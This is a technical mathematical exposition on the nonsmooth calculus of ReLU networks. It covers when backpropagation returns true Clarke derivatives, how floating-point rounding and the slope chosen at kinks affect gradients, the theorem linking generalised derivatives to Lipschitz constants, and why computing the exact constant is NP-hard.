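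Pauwels (2023), in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, studies a better formula. It takes Clarke subgradients (u, w) of F in both variables jointly, keeps those with w = 0 and returns u. In the example, the subgradients on the line y = x are (s, −s), so w = 0 implies u = 0, which is correct. Pauwels proves that this formula gives a conservative field when F is tame, provided the maximisers exist and stay within a bounded region near each x. Path differentiability of F is not enough. Pauwels constructs a path-differentiable F for which the method based on this formula can stay still at every input, although no input is a critical point of f in any reasonable sense.

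The proof uses a simpler test for conservativity. For a tame field, it is enough to check smooth, tame loops, as long as the loops and the field are definable in the same o-minimal structure. To see why they must share a structure, let D be the unit disc at each point of the graph of the exponential function and {0} elsewhere. A semialgebraic loop meets the graph at only finitely many points, so D passes the test on every such loop. It fails along the graph, which is definable only in a larger structure.

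Conservative Jacobians also have an implicit function theorem, which gives the derivative of a solution when the equations that determine it have kinks. *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) builds on this calculus to train controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step. *The adjoint state method for parametric definable optimization without smoothness or uniqueness* (2026) uses conservative fields for tame problems whose solutions need not be unique.

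## When backpropagation returns the true Clarke derivative

For the network in our running example, the chain rule can return the spurious vector (2, 0) at the origin. If we searched for the largest derivative among everything the chain rule can return, this vector would give an l2 Lipschitz constant of 2 instead of √2. The search needs a derivative that is correct at every input, but conservative fields guarantee this only at almost every input.

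### General position

A neuron's zero set is the set of inputs at which its ReLU receives zero. In the first layer this is a line, plane or hyperplane. In later layers it can bend where it crosses the zero sets of earlier neurons. A network with d inputs is in general position if the zero sets of any k of its neurons either do not meet or meet in finitely many flat pieces of dimension d − k. For two inputs, this means that two zero sets can meet only at isolated points and three cannot share a point.

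The running network fails this test because its three lines meet at the origin. The identity written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) also fails, because both of its neurons have the zero set {0}, and the test allows no two zero sets to meet when a network has only one input.

Jordan and Dimakis prove that when a network is in general position, the chain rule always returns an element of the Clarke Jacobian, whichever slopes between 0 and 1 it uses at the kinks. The main step is to show that a point x on exactly k zero sets touches 2ᵏ linear regions, one for each way of switching the k corresponding neurons on or off. The chain rule therefore cannot use a pattern, such as (on, on, off), that occurs in none of the regions touching x.

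The proof is by induction on k. If we remove the deepest of the k neurons, the induction hypothesis says that x touches 2ᵏ⁻¹ regions of the smaller network. These regions share a face P, on which the other k − 1 neurons all receive zero. By general position, the removed neuron's zero set cuts through P, leaving part of P on each side. Since P is a face of each of these regions, the zero set also cuts each of them in two, which gives 2ᵏ.

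The chain rule's output changes linearly as we vary one neuron's slope and hold the others fixed. An output computed with fractional slopes is therefore a weighted average of outputs computed with slopes of only 0 and 1, each of which is the gradient of a piece touching x.

Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem as an equality between the chain-rule set and the Clarke Jacobian. This is correct for networks with one hidden layer, but deeper networks multiply slopes together, and the chain-rule set may then not be convex. For example, let

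m = ReLU(x1 + 11) + ReLU(x2 − x1) − 11 and f = 2·ReLU(m) − ReLU(m + 10).

This network is in general position, and near the origin it equals |max(x1, x2)| − 10. At the origin the chain rule returns (2t − 1)·(1 − s, s), where s and t are the slopes chosen for the two neurons at their kinks. These vectors form the two touching triangles from Bolte and Pauwels's example. The vector (1/2, −1/2) is in the Clarke subdifferential but in neither triangle, so the equality holds only after taking the convex hull of the chain-rule set. Taking the hull doesn't change Lipschitz constants, because a norm has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull.

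In a second theorem, Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for a fixed architecture, the parameter settings that violate general position have volume zero. They add neurons one at a time. A new neuron can break general position only if its zero set lines up with an intersection of earlier zero sets. Changing the new neuron's bias shifts its zero set without moving the earlier ones. There are finitely many intersections to avoid, so for any given weights, only finitely many bias values break general position.

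### Shifting one bias

The running network is one of the exceptions, but a tiny change to the bias of its third neuron puts it in general position. For ε > 0, replacing ReLU(x1) with ReLU(x1 + ε) moves the line x1 = 0 left, and replacing it with ReLU(x1 − ε) moves the line right. In both cases the three lines no longer share a point and instead form a small triangle.

| Third neuron | Corners of the new triangle | Gradient on the triangle | l2 Lipschitz constant |
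|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + ε) | (0, 0), (−ε, ε), (−ε, −ε) | (−1, 0) | √2 |
| ReLU(x1) | no triangle | none | √2 |
| ReLU(x1 − ε) | (0, 0), (ε, ε), (ε, −ε) | (2, 0) | 2 |

On the right-hand triangle, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both positive but x1 is less than ε, so the first two neurons are on and the third is off. No input of the original network produces this pattern. The vectors (2, 0) and (−1, 0) are also the two corners of the chain-rule hexagon that lie outside the Clarke rectangle, so these incorrect chain-rule outputs for the original network are true gradients of nearby networks.

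Each shifted network differs from the original by at most ε at every input, and each triangle has area ε². However small ε is, one shift leaves the Lipschitz constant at √2 and the other raises it to 2. The theorem applies to both shifted networks, and backpropagation is correct on both.

A property that holds for almost every network therefore does not imply that the Lipschitz constant is stable. Adding random noise to the weights puts a network in general position with probability one, but the constant of the noisy network may be far from that of the original. A tiny shift can make the constant jump up but not down. The slope between two fixed inputs changes by at most ε divided by the distance between them, so networks close to the original have nearly the same slope between those inputs.

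### Networks without biases or with shared weights

The measure-zero theorem depends on each neuron having its own bias. In a network with no biases, every neuron receives zero at the origin, so general position fails whenever there are more neurons than inputs. Bias-free networks form a set of measure zero among networks with biases, so the theorem does not cover them.

Convolutional layers, which are common in image classifiers, apply the same weights and bias at many positions. This can also force zero sets to meet. Take a signal with two values, pad it to (x1, x1, x2, x2) by repeating the ends, and apply a filter with weights w1 and w2 and bias b. The three neurons receive

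(w1 + w2)·x1 + b, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and (w1 + w2)·x2 + b.

All three are zero when x1 = x2 = −b/(w1 + w2), so their zero sets share a point in the plane. Here almost every choice of the shared weights violates general position.

Backpropagation may still be correct when general position fails. In *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*, Tian and So (2023) found a necessary and sufficient condition for the chain rule to be exact in networks with one hidden layer. They treat the training loss as a function of the weights, but the same algebra works for a network as a function of its inputs. At a given input, the neurons at their kinks fall into two groups according to the sign of their output weights. The chain rule gives exactly the Clarke subdifferential if and only if the span of one group's incoming weight vectors intersects the span of the other's only at zero.

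In the running network, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the positive group span the whole plane. This span contains (1, 0) from the negative group, so the condition fails at the origin. If we change the minus sign in front of ReLU(x1) to a plus, the negative group is empty and the chain rule becomes exact, even though the three lines still meet.

Checking this condition takes only routine linear algebra, but richer networks are much harder to test. At a local minimum, 0 must be a Fréchet subgradient. One run of backpropagation can check the corresponding condition for a smooth network, but Tian and So prove that the same test for piecewise linear functions is co-NP-hard, even approximately, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The result covers the loss of a shallow network with convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, an operation that keeps the largest value in each patch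 of an image. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) proves that several related tests are hard and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the Clarke sum rule that applies to any piecewise affine function written in a particular form. It is an open question whether the tests stay hard when the number of inputs is fixed.

Even an efficient exact test has limited use in practice, because training rarely stops exactly on a kink. The slope of |x| is 1 at both 10⁻⁹ and 1,000, so it doesn't show how close the kink is. For networks with one hidden layer, Tian and So adjust the weights slightly so that neuron inputs close to zero become exactly zero, then test the adjusted network. This method never wrongly accepts a point, because it accepts only after finding a nearby point that passes the exact test.

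### Derivatives with respect to the weights

Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights and biases, with the input held fixed. Biases help much more with these derivatives than with derivatives with respect to the input. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, prove that if every neuron has its own bias, backpropagation returns the true derivative with respect to the parameters wherever one exists. Where none exists, it returns a Clarke subgradient, provided that the slope of ReLU at zero is set to 0 or 1. This holds because a small change to a neuron's bias switches that neuron on or off independently of the others, so every activation pattern the chain rule might use occurs at nearby parameter values.

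This result does not carry over to Lipschitz constants, which involve derivatives with respect to the input. At the origin of the running network, we can produce the pattern (on, on, off) by changing the biases but not by changing the input. That choice of slopes at the kinks therefore gives a valid gradient for training but not for computing the Lipschitz constant.

*What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?* (Park, Chun and Lee, 2024) extends the result to minibatch training, the usual setting, where the loss is averaged over a small group of inputs. Changing a bias then affects the neuron for all of those inputs at once, but this causes no difficulty for ReLU. Using slope 0 at every kink, for instance, matches what happens when all the biases decrease slightly.

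Park and colleagues prove that backpropagation can leave the Clarke subdifferential when an activation function has two kinks and the slopes used at them come from different sides. For example, ReLU6, defined as min(max(0, x), 6), has kinks at 0 and 6, and PyTorch uses slope 0 at both. That is the slope just to the left of 0 but just to the right of 6. If one input puts a neuron at 0 and another puts it at 6, no single small change to the neuron's bias gives slope 0 for both inputs.

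Their guarantee for ReLU also covers convolutional layers whose biases are shared between positions, the usual normalisation layers, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It applies to modern image classifiers such as ConvNeXt, but they give a counterexample for networks with max-pooling. For max-pooling networks, they derived a sufficient condition that a linear program can check, and tested it while training three image classifiers on CIFAR-10. In VGG11, one of the three, the first pooling layer had ties that could affect the gradient at about 1,436 of the 7,820 training steps. The condition still held at every step for all three, so backpropagation always returned a Clarke subgradient.

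### Algorithms that always return a Clarke subgradient

We can also avoid impossible patterns by changing the algorithm. In *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, Kakade and Lee (2018) choose a random direction v and compute each intermediate value together with its rate of change as the input moves in that direction. When a ReLU receives exactly zero, they treat the ReLU as on or off according to the sign of its input's rate of change. They then run ordinary backpropagation with those choices.

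At the origin of the running network, moving in the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) changes the inputs to the three neurons at rates 1.4, −0.2 and 0.6. The algorithm therefore uses the pattern (on, off, on) and returns (0, 1), the gradient of the piece that v points into. No direction gives (on, on, off), because the same small step determines all three choices. For the identity written with two ReLUs, v = 1 and v = −1 both give the correct slope, 1.

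With probability one, the result is a Clarke subgradient, and computing it takes at most six times as long as evaluating the function. Kakade and Lee recommend a version that needs less memory and takes at most ten times as long as an evaluation. Their proof excludes some ways of writing a branch. For example, a program that tests x³ ≥ 0 instead of x ≥ 0 computes the same ReLU, but the derivative of x³ at 0 is zero, so it does not indicate which branch to take.

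Deterministic methods are older. Khan and Barton (2012) compute an element of the Clarke Jacobian for any finite composition of absolute values and continuously differentiable functions. This includes ReLU networks, because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. Related methods use Yurii Nesterov's lexicographic derivative, which settles ties by trying one direction, then a second for any ties that remain, and so on. As Kakade and Lee point out, the computation these methods need often grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Khan (2018) reduces the computation by using a few quick probing steps to fix each kink to one of its linear branches, then running ordinary backpropagation.

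Each of these methods returns one element of the Clarke derivative, but not necessarily the largest. At the origin of the running network, Kakade and Lee's algorithm can return (0, 0) or (1, 1), depending on v.

### Exact zeros in floating-point arithmetic

Theorems that hold for almost every input or parameter treat these as real numbers. A computer stores only finitely many numbers, and any finite set has volume zero, so backpropagation can be wrong at every number a computer can represent without contradicting these theorems. In their 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues give a program for which this happens. The program computes a straight line, but its calculation includes a pair of kinks that cancel at each representable number.

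Suppose that, as in ordinary networks, each neuron has its own bias, and let n be the total number of kinks in the activation functions of all the neurons. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a given input, the network is non-differentiable at a fraction of at most n/N of the representable parameter settings, where N is the number of values each parameter can take. For a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, this bound is about 0.02%. However, it applies to one input at a time and counts all representable values equally, while training uses many inputs and real weights occupy a narrow range.

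Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, measured how often the slope chosen for ReLU at zero matters in practice. They trained two copies of a network on MNIST handwritten digits with the same starting weights and minibatches, using slope 0 at zero in one copy and slope 1 in the other. In exact arithmetic, the two copies would stay identical with probability one. In 32-bit arithmetic, they were identical until iteration 65, when a neuron's input was exactly zero, and then they diverged. The smallest inputs to the neurons were typically between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The copies did not diverge in 64-bit arithmetic.

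They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and compared the two slopes on every minibatch of MNIST.

| | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight settings with at least one affected minibatch | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of all minibatches affected | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 0% |
| Median size of the difference, relative to the gradient with slope 0 | 117 | 25 | 0 |

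The 40% figure is the share of weight settings for which the choice matters on at least one minibatch in the dataset. In 32-bit arithmetic, the choice changed only about two gradients in a million, but those changes were enormous.

The rare changes can still affect training. When Bertoin and colleagues trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, test accuracy fell when the slope assigned to ReLU at zero differed from 0 by more than about 0.1. Batch normalisation removed the effect on VGG11, and Adam, a widely used training algorithm, reduced it. The usual choice of 0 was the most stable.

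Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, found a different kind of error in max-pooling. When four values tie for the maximum, a program can assign the whole derivative to one of them or a quarter to each. If all four values equal 1.4·t, both rules give a derivative of 1.4 with respect to t in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic their results differ by about 6·10⁻⁸ because the additions round differently. Two gradients can therefore differ because of a wrong choice at a kink or because of ordinary rounding, and Boustany distinguishes these cases by the size of the difference. In 64-bit networks with max-pooling, all the differences came from rounding, while in 16-bit networks the large differences caused by kinks appeared for every set of weights tested.

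## The largest generalised derivative equals the Lipschitz constant

By definition, finding a Lipschitz constant means comparing every pair of inputs. A theorem about Clarke's derivative replaces the pairs with single inputs, which gives algorithms something they can search. Let f be a Lipschitz function from an open convex set X in Rⁿ to Rᵐ. Then

L(f, X) = supremum of ‖G‖_{α,β} over all x in X and all G in ∂f(x),

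where ‖G‖_{α,β} is the largest value of ‖G·v‖_β over all v with ‖v‖_α ≤ 1. If f has a single output, this is the dual norm of G. If f is an affine map Ax + b, then ∂f(x) = {A} at every x and the constant is ‖A‖_{α,β}.

The longest Clarke subgradients of the running example network are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its Lipschitz constant is therefore √2 for the l2 norm on inputs, 1 for the l1 norm and 2 for the l∞ norm.

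Jordan and Dimakis proved the theorem for several outputs and arbitrary norms because earlier methods relied on results that covered only smooth functions with one output. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) restates the theorem for convex functions only, which would exclude the network in the running example. The theorem does not require the function to be convex, although it does require a convex domain.

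### Derivatives never exceed the constant

One half of the proof is short. Suppose f is differentiable at z, with Jacobian J(z), and let v be a direction with ‖v‖_α = 1. Since X is open, z + t·v lies in X for small t > 0, so

‖f(z + t·v) − f(z)‖_β / t ≤ L.

As t shrinks to 0, the left-hand side tends to ‖J(z)·v‖_β. This holds for every v, so ‖J(z)‖_{α,β} ≤ L.

The Clarke Jacobian also contains limits of such matrices and weighted averages of those limits, all of which have norm at most L. The norm is continuous, so taking limits preserves this bound. By the triangle inequality, the norm of a weighted average is at most the largest norm among the matrices averaged. For example, the midpoint of (0, 1) and (1, 1) is (1/2, 1), whose length is about 1.12, less than the length of (1, 1), which is √2.

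The supremum over the whole Clarke Jacobian therefore equals the supremum over differentiable points, but it may be attained only at a kink. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, the function |t| − t²/2 has slope 1 − t for t > 0 and −1 − t for t < 0. These slopes come arbitrarily close to 1 and −1 without reaching them, but the Clarke subdifferential at 0 is [−1, 1], which contains both. A ReLU network has only finitely many gradients, so one of them always attains the supremum.

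### Slopes never exceed derivatives

Let S be the supremum of ‖J(z)‖_{α,β} over the points z in X where the function is differentiable. The other half of the proof shows that the slope between any two points x and y is at most S. For a smooth function, we would integrate the derivative along the segment from x to y. But in the running network, every point on the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3) is a kink, so there is no Jacobian to integrate.

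Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, avoid the problem by smoothing the function. They replace f(x) with a weighted average of the values of f in a small ball around x, using smooth weights. Call the result f_ε, where ε is the radius of the ball. The proof then has three steps:

1. The function f_ε is smooth, and its Jacobian at x is the same weighted average of the Jacobians of f in the ball. The points where f has no Jacobian have volume zero and do not affect the average. Its norm is therefore at most S.
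2. The segment lies inside X because X is convex, and for small ε so do the balls around its points. The ordinary mean value theorem then gives ‖f_ε(y) − f_ε(x)‖_β ≤ S·‖y − x‖_α. With several outputs, we apply it to c·f_ε, choosing the vector c so that c·(f_ε(y) − f_ε(x)) equals the norm on the left and c has dual norm 1.
3. As ε shrinks to 0, f_ε converges to f at every point, so f satisfies the same inequality.

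On the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3), a symmetric average gives the gradient (1/2, 1) when ε is small enough, so it gives the correct slope of 1 along the segment.

The first step requires f to be Lipschitz. It fails for the Cantor function, which rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is 0 at almost every point. Averaging its derivatives would give 0 instead of 1.

The proof also shows that the supremum stays the same if we discard a set of volume zero from the points where the function is differentiable, because such a set doesn't affect the average.

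Jordan and Dimakis work along the segment itself. Although f may have no Jacobian there, it has a rate of change along the segment at almost every point, and at some point this rate is at least the average slope. They then look for a nearby point where f is differentiable and changes almost as fast in the same direction. Their argument for this step has a gap, because they choose the nearby point to suit a particular step length t and then let t shrink while keeping the point fixed. The claim is true, and shifting a short segment sideways repairs the proof. By Fubini's theorem, f is differentiable at almost every point of almost every parallel segment. The average slope of f along a slightly shifted segment is nearly the same, so the derivative in that direction must be nearly as large at some point of the shifted segment where f is differentiable.

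### Why the region must be open and convex

Jordan and Dimakis state the theorem for any open set, but Nazarov and colleagues point out that the proof uses convexity. The following one-input network shows that the theorem is false without it:

f(x) = 10·(ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2)).

Let f be the function that equals 0 up to x = 1, rises with slope 10 until x = 2, and then stays at 10. Let X consist of the two intervals (0, 1) and (2, 3). The derivative of f is 0 at every point of X, so the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of 0. But the slope between 1 − ε and 2 + ε is 10/(1 + 2ε), which tends to 10 as ε shrinks, so the Lipschitz constant on X is 10.

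The equality can also fail on a connected region. Take a U-shaped region with arms 10 units long and 1 unit apart. Suppose f is 0 along the bottom, rises with slope 1 up the right arm and falls with slope 1 up the left arm. No derivative exceeds 1 in size, but the values of f at the tops of the arms differ by 20 across a gap of 1. Derivatives limit how much f changes per unit of distance travelled inside the region, whereas the Lipschitz constant uses straight-line distance.

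The omission rarely matters in practice, because most methods work on balls, boxes or other convex regions. For a nonconvex region, the supremum over an open convex set containing it is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the one-input example, the interval (0, 3) gives an upper bound of 10.

The equality can also fail when the set is not open. For example, the closed ball of radius 4 around (4, 1) touches the line x1 = 0 at the point (0, 1). The running network's Lipschitz constant on this ball is 1, but its Clarke subdifferential at (0, 1) includes (1, 1), the gradient of a piece that lies outside the ball. Dirksen and colleagues allow closed convex sets but take the supremum over interior points only, which gives the correct value.

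### A proof for tame functions

For tame functions, Nazarov and colleagues prove the equality without smoothing or Lebesgue integration. They bend the segment slightly so that it meets the kinks at only finitely many points.

Let X be a definable open convex set, and let B be a definable set of dimension less than n, such as the set of points where a definable function is not differentiable. Their path lemma states that for any two points x and y of X and any ε > 0, there is a path from x to y inside X with these properties:

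- it consists of finitely many straight pieces;
- its length is at most ‖y − x‖_α + ε;
- it meets B only at the ends of the pieces.

To construct the path, we use the hyperplane that bisects the segment at right angles. Each point z of X on this hyperplane gives a bent path that runs straight from x to z and then straight from z to y. We call z bad if its path meets B at infinitely many points. Since B is definable, the path of a bad point must share an interval with B.

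Paths through different points z meet only at x and y, so each bad point contributes its own one-dimensional part of B. The dimension of B is therefore at least one more than that of the set of bad points. Since B has dimension at most n − 1, the set of bad points has dimension at most n − 2 and cannot fill any part of the hyperplane, which has dimension n − 1. We can therefore choose a good point as close to the midpoint as we like and cut its path wherever it crosses B.

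For the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3) in the running network, the midpoint is (0, 2) and the hyperplane is the line x2 = 2. The midpoint is bad, but (δ, 2) is good for any small δ > 0. The two halves of the path through (δ, 2) lie, apart from their ends, in the piece where f = x2. Along this path f rises by 2, and the path's length, 2·√(1 + δ²), can be made as close to 2 as we like by taking δ small enough.

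The rest of the proof is ordinary calculus. On each straight piece, f is differentiable between the ends, and by the monotonicity theorem its rate of change has at most finitely many jumps. The usual Riemann integral therefore recovers the change in f, which is at most S times the length of the piece. Adding up the pieces gives

‖f(y) − f(x)‖_β ≤ S·(‖y − x‖_α + ε),

and ε can be as small as we like.

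Without tameness, there may be no such path. For example, there is none for the Lipschitz function with a kink at every rational number between 0 and 1, since every interval in that range contains infinitely many kinks. Smoothing still works for this function.

### How much of the Clarke derivative we need

An algorithm rarely computes a whole Clarke Jacobian. Nazarov and colleagues prove that for a tame function it does not have to. They call a set-valued map D good for f if

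- D(x) is a subset of the Clarke Jacobian at every x in X, and
- D(x) is nonempty at almost every x in X.

If f is definable and Lipschitz on a definable open convex set X, then every good map gives the correct constant:

L(f, X) = supremum of ‖G‖_{α,β} over all x in X and all G in D(x).

The map D does not have to be definable. It can return the ordinary Jacobian where one exists and nothing elsewhere, or an arbitrary element of the Clarke Jacobian at each input. For functions with one output, it can be the Fréchet or limiting subdifferential. Backpropagation gives a good map for every ReLU network in general position, because its output is then always in the Clarke Jacobian.

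The proof uses the fact that a definable function has a continuous derivative near almost every point, where its Clarke Jacobian contains only the ordinary Jacobian. At almost every such point, a good map must return an element of the Clarke Jacobian, so it returns the ordinary Jacobian. The supremum over D is therefore at least the supremum over almost all differentiable points, which is L. It is at most L because D is always contained in the Clarke Jacobian.

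This argument fails for the functions whose Clarke subdifferential is [−1, 1] everywhere. For them, D(x) = {0} is a good map that gives 0, while the Lipschitz constant is 1. The slope theorem still holds, but the choice of element now matters because the gradient is not the only one available.

The proof uses tameness only to ensure that the Clarke Jacobian is a single matrix at almost every point. By Bolte and Pauwels's result on conservative fields, path-differentiable functions also have this property, so the theorem extends to them.

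### Upper bounds from the chain rule

When a network is not in general position, the chain rule can return vectors outside the Clarke subdifferential, and the good-map theorem no longer applies. The supremum over everything the chain rule can return is still an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) relies on this fact because its method maximises over chain-rule derivatives.

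They allow the slope of ReLU at zero to be either 0 or 1. Allowing the values in between would not change the supremum, because it would only add weighted averages of the outputs obtained with 0 and 1. The resulting map D is a conservative field for the network, as is Jordan and Dimakis's chain-rule set.

Let S_D be the largest dual norm of any vector in D(x), over all x in the convex region. Now follow the segment γ(t) = x + t·(y − x) from t = 0 to t = 1. Its velocity is y − x, so by the chain rule along curves,

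d/dt f(γ(t)) = v·(y − x) for every v in D(γ(t)), at almost every t.

The right-hand side is at most S_D·‖y − x‖ in absolute value. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ S_D·‖y − x‖, so L ≤ S_D.

The bound is not always exact. In the running network, the effect of the spurious vector (2, 0) depends on the norm. The table includes the layer-product bound, calculated with the same norm at every layer.

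| Norm on the inputs | Lipschitz constant | Largest chain-rule derivative | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| l2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 | 3 |
| l∞ | 2 | 2 | 6 |

For the l∞ norm, which Chen and colleagues use in their experiments, the chain-rule bound happens to be exact in this example. The last three columns keep this order for every ReLU network with these norms. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1 cannot increase a norm, so no chain-rule derivative has a norm larger than the product of the layer norms.

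There is no general limit on how far S_D can exceed L. For any K > 0, the expression

(K + 1)·x − K·ReLU(x) + K·ReLU(−x)

equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. With both ReLU slopes set to 0 at zero, the chain rule gives K + 1. Jordan and Dimakis's formula for the identity is the case K = 1.

The kinks have volume zero, but they are hard to leave out of the search because optimisation solvers generally work with conditions such as z ≥ 0 rather than z > 0, where z is the input to a neuron. At z = 0 the conditions for "on" and "off" both hold, so the solver can combine the states of different neurons in whatever way gives the largest value, which causes the error in the running example. PyTorch, which uses slope 0 at every kink, returns (0, 0) at the origin, and a program that used slope 1 at every kink would return (1, 0). Both are true gradients of nearby pieces. Getting (2, 0) requires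 using slope 0 for some neurons and slope 1 for others.

Sometimes we can safely remove the troublesome inputs. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number leaves the activation pattern unchanged. Dirksen and colleagues use this to restrict the search to the unit sphere. For the running network, this excludes the origin and reduces the chain-rule bound in the l2 norm from 2 to the exact value, √2. The restriction would not help if the network had a third input, x3, whose weights were all zero, because the three neurons would then receive zero along the whole x3 axis, which meets the sphere.

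### A reviewer's shorter proof

In the NeurIPS meta-review of *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen and colleagues, 2020), the area chair found conservative fields "a bit opaque to most readers" and offered an elementary proof instead. The Clarke subdifferential is the convex hull of limits of gradients at nearby differentiable points, and the largest norm occurs at a corner of this hull. Every corner is one of these limits, so it is enough to maximise the gradient norm over differentiable points. The area chair concluded that the values chosen at the kinks do not matter.

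Chen and colleagues printed the argument in their appendix, with thanks, and agreed that it was essentially valid for ReLU networks. They objected that it assumes the chain rule gives the true gradient at almost every input. That assumption can fail when a kink involves more than one variable, as in the maximum of two copies of x. They kept the proof that uses conservative fields because it also covers operations such as max-pooling.

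Berner, Elbrächter and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks*, had already proved the missing step for ReLU. Suppose a ReLU receives the value u(x), where u is a Lipschitz function of the network's input. Even if the set of inputs where u(x) = 0 has positive volume, the derivative of u is 0 at almost every point of that set. The chain rule multiplies this derivative by the slope assigned to ReLU at zero, so the choice of slope makes no difference there. Where u(x) is not 0, ReLU has an ordinary derivative at u(x). Applying this argument layer by layer shows that the chain rule is correct at almost every input, whatever slope we choose at zero. The result extends to every locally Lipschitz activation function that acts on each neuron separately and has at most countably many kinks.

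With this step added, the area chair's argument proves that the chain-rule supremum is an upper bound on L for ReLU networks. The supremum over differentiable points is L by the slope theorem. The chain rule gives the true gradient at almost all of these points, and including more vectors cannot lower the supremum. The conclusion that choices at the kinks do not matter is correct only if the search avoids the kinks.

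### Why lower bounds are more fragile

The norm of any true derivative is a lower bound on L, so one derivative is enough. An upper bound has to cover the derivatives at almost every input. Including false derivatives can loosen an upper bound but not invalidate it, whereas a lower bound computed from a false derivative is wrong if that derivative's norm exceeds L.

For Jordan and Dimakis's formula for the identity, PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0. The identity's Lipschitz constant is 1, so reporting 2 as a lower bound would be wrong by a factor of two. A wrong derivative that is too small in norm still gives a valid lower bound. For example, Dirksen and colleagues write the identity as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and taking slope 0 at both kinks gives 0 at x = 0, which is a valid but useless lower bound.

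Nazarov and colleagues guarantee that their sampled values are lower bounds only when each derivative lies in the Clarke Jacobian. In exact arithmetic, this condition holds with probability one when the inputs are drawn from a continuous distribution, or when the input is fixed and nonzero and the weights are random, as in a network before training. For wide random networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues prove that the gradient at a single input gives a lower bound within a logarithmic factor of the true Lipschitz constant for the l2 and l∞ norms.

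The risk of a false gradient is greater for inputs chosen by hand, such as an all-zero image, or by an optimiser that stops on a kink. Chen and colleagues compare their upper bounds with the largest gradient norm at 50,000 random points, and treat an upper bound below that value as a sign of error. If a sampled gradient were false and its norm too large, a correct upper bound could fail this check.

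## The cost of the exact Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest of finitely many gradient norms, one for each activation pattern that occurs. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, so checking them one at a time is impractical beyond a few dozen neurons. Hardness proofs suggest that no method is fast on every network.

### Steep gradients and maximum cuts

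Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the l2 constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. Their problem is to decide, given two weight matrices and a number ℓ, whether the network's Lipschitz constant is at most ℓ. NP-hard means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in NP, so none exists unless P = NP.

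Building a network that solves a known hard problem shows where the difficulty comes from. In the maximum cut problem, we split the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The network has one input for each edge and one neuron for each vertex. Each input has weight 1 into the neuron for one end of its edge and weight −1 into the neuron for the other end, and every output weight is 1.

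If the neurons in a set S are on, the gradient is the sum of their weight vectors. An edge with both ends in S contributes 1 − 1 = 0, and an edge with exactly one end in S contributes 1 or −1. The squared l2 length of the gradient is therefore the number of edges that leave S. For a triangle, the weight vectors are (1, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1). Each has squared length 2, as does the sum of any two, and all three add up to zero, so the largest squared length is 2, which is the maximum cut of a triangle.

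We still need every set S to occur as an activation pattern, so we give each neuron its own extra input with a small weight δ. The weight vectors are then linearly independent, so each pattern occurs for some input. The extra inputs add δ² to the squared length for each neuron that is on. With n vertices and δ = 1/(n + 1), they add less than 1 in total, so the squared Lipschitz constant, rounded down, is the size of the maximum cut.

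This network is convex and in general position, so backpropagation is correct everywhere. The hardness comes from the number of patterns, not from false derivatives at kinks.

### Independent sets and approximation

An NP-hard quantity may still be easy to approximate. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm for maximum cut always finds a cut with at least 87% of the largest possible number of edges. Jordan and Dimakis showed that Lipschitz constants are much harder to approximate, at least for the l1 and l∞ norms. They started from the maximum independent set problem, the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them.

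Their network has one input xᵢ for each vertex i. The first layer clips each input to the interval from −1 to 1, using two ReLUs:

ψ(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

The second layer has one neuron for each vertex. If vertex i has dᵢ neighbours, its neuron receives

ψ(xᵢ) − (the sum of ψ(xⱼ) over the neighbours j) − (dᵢ + 1 − ε),

where ε is a small positive number. The first two terms together cannot exceed dᵢ + 1, so the neuron is on only when xᵢ is close to 1 or above it and every neighbour's input is close to −1 or below it. Two adjacent vertices therefore cannot both have their neurons on, and the neurons that are on always form an independent set. Conversely, every independent set occurs. We set its inputs just below 1 and all the others just above −1.

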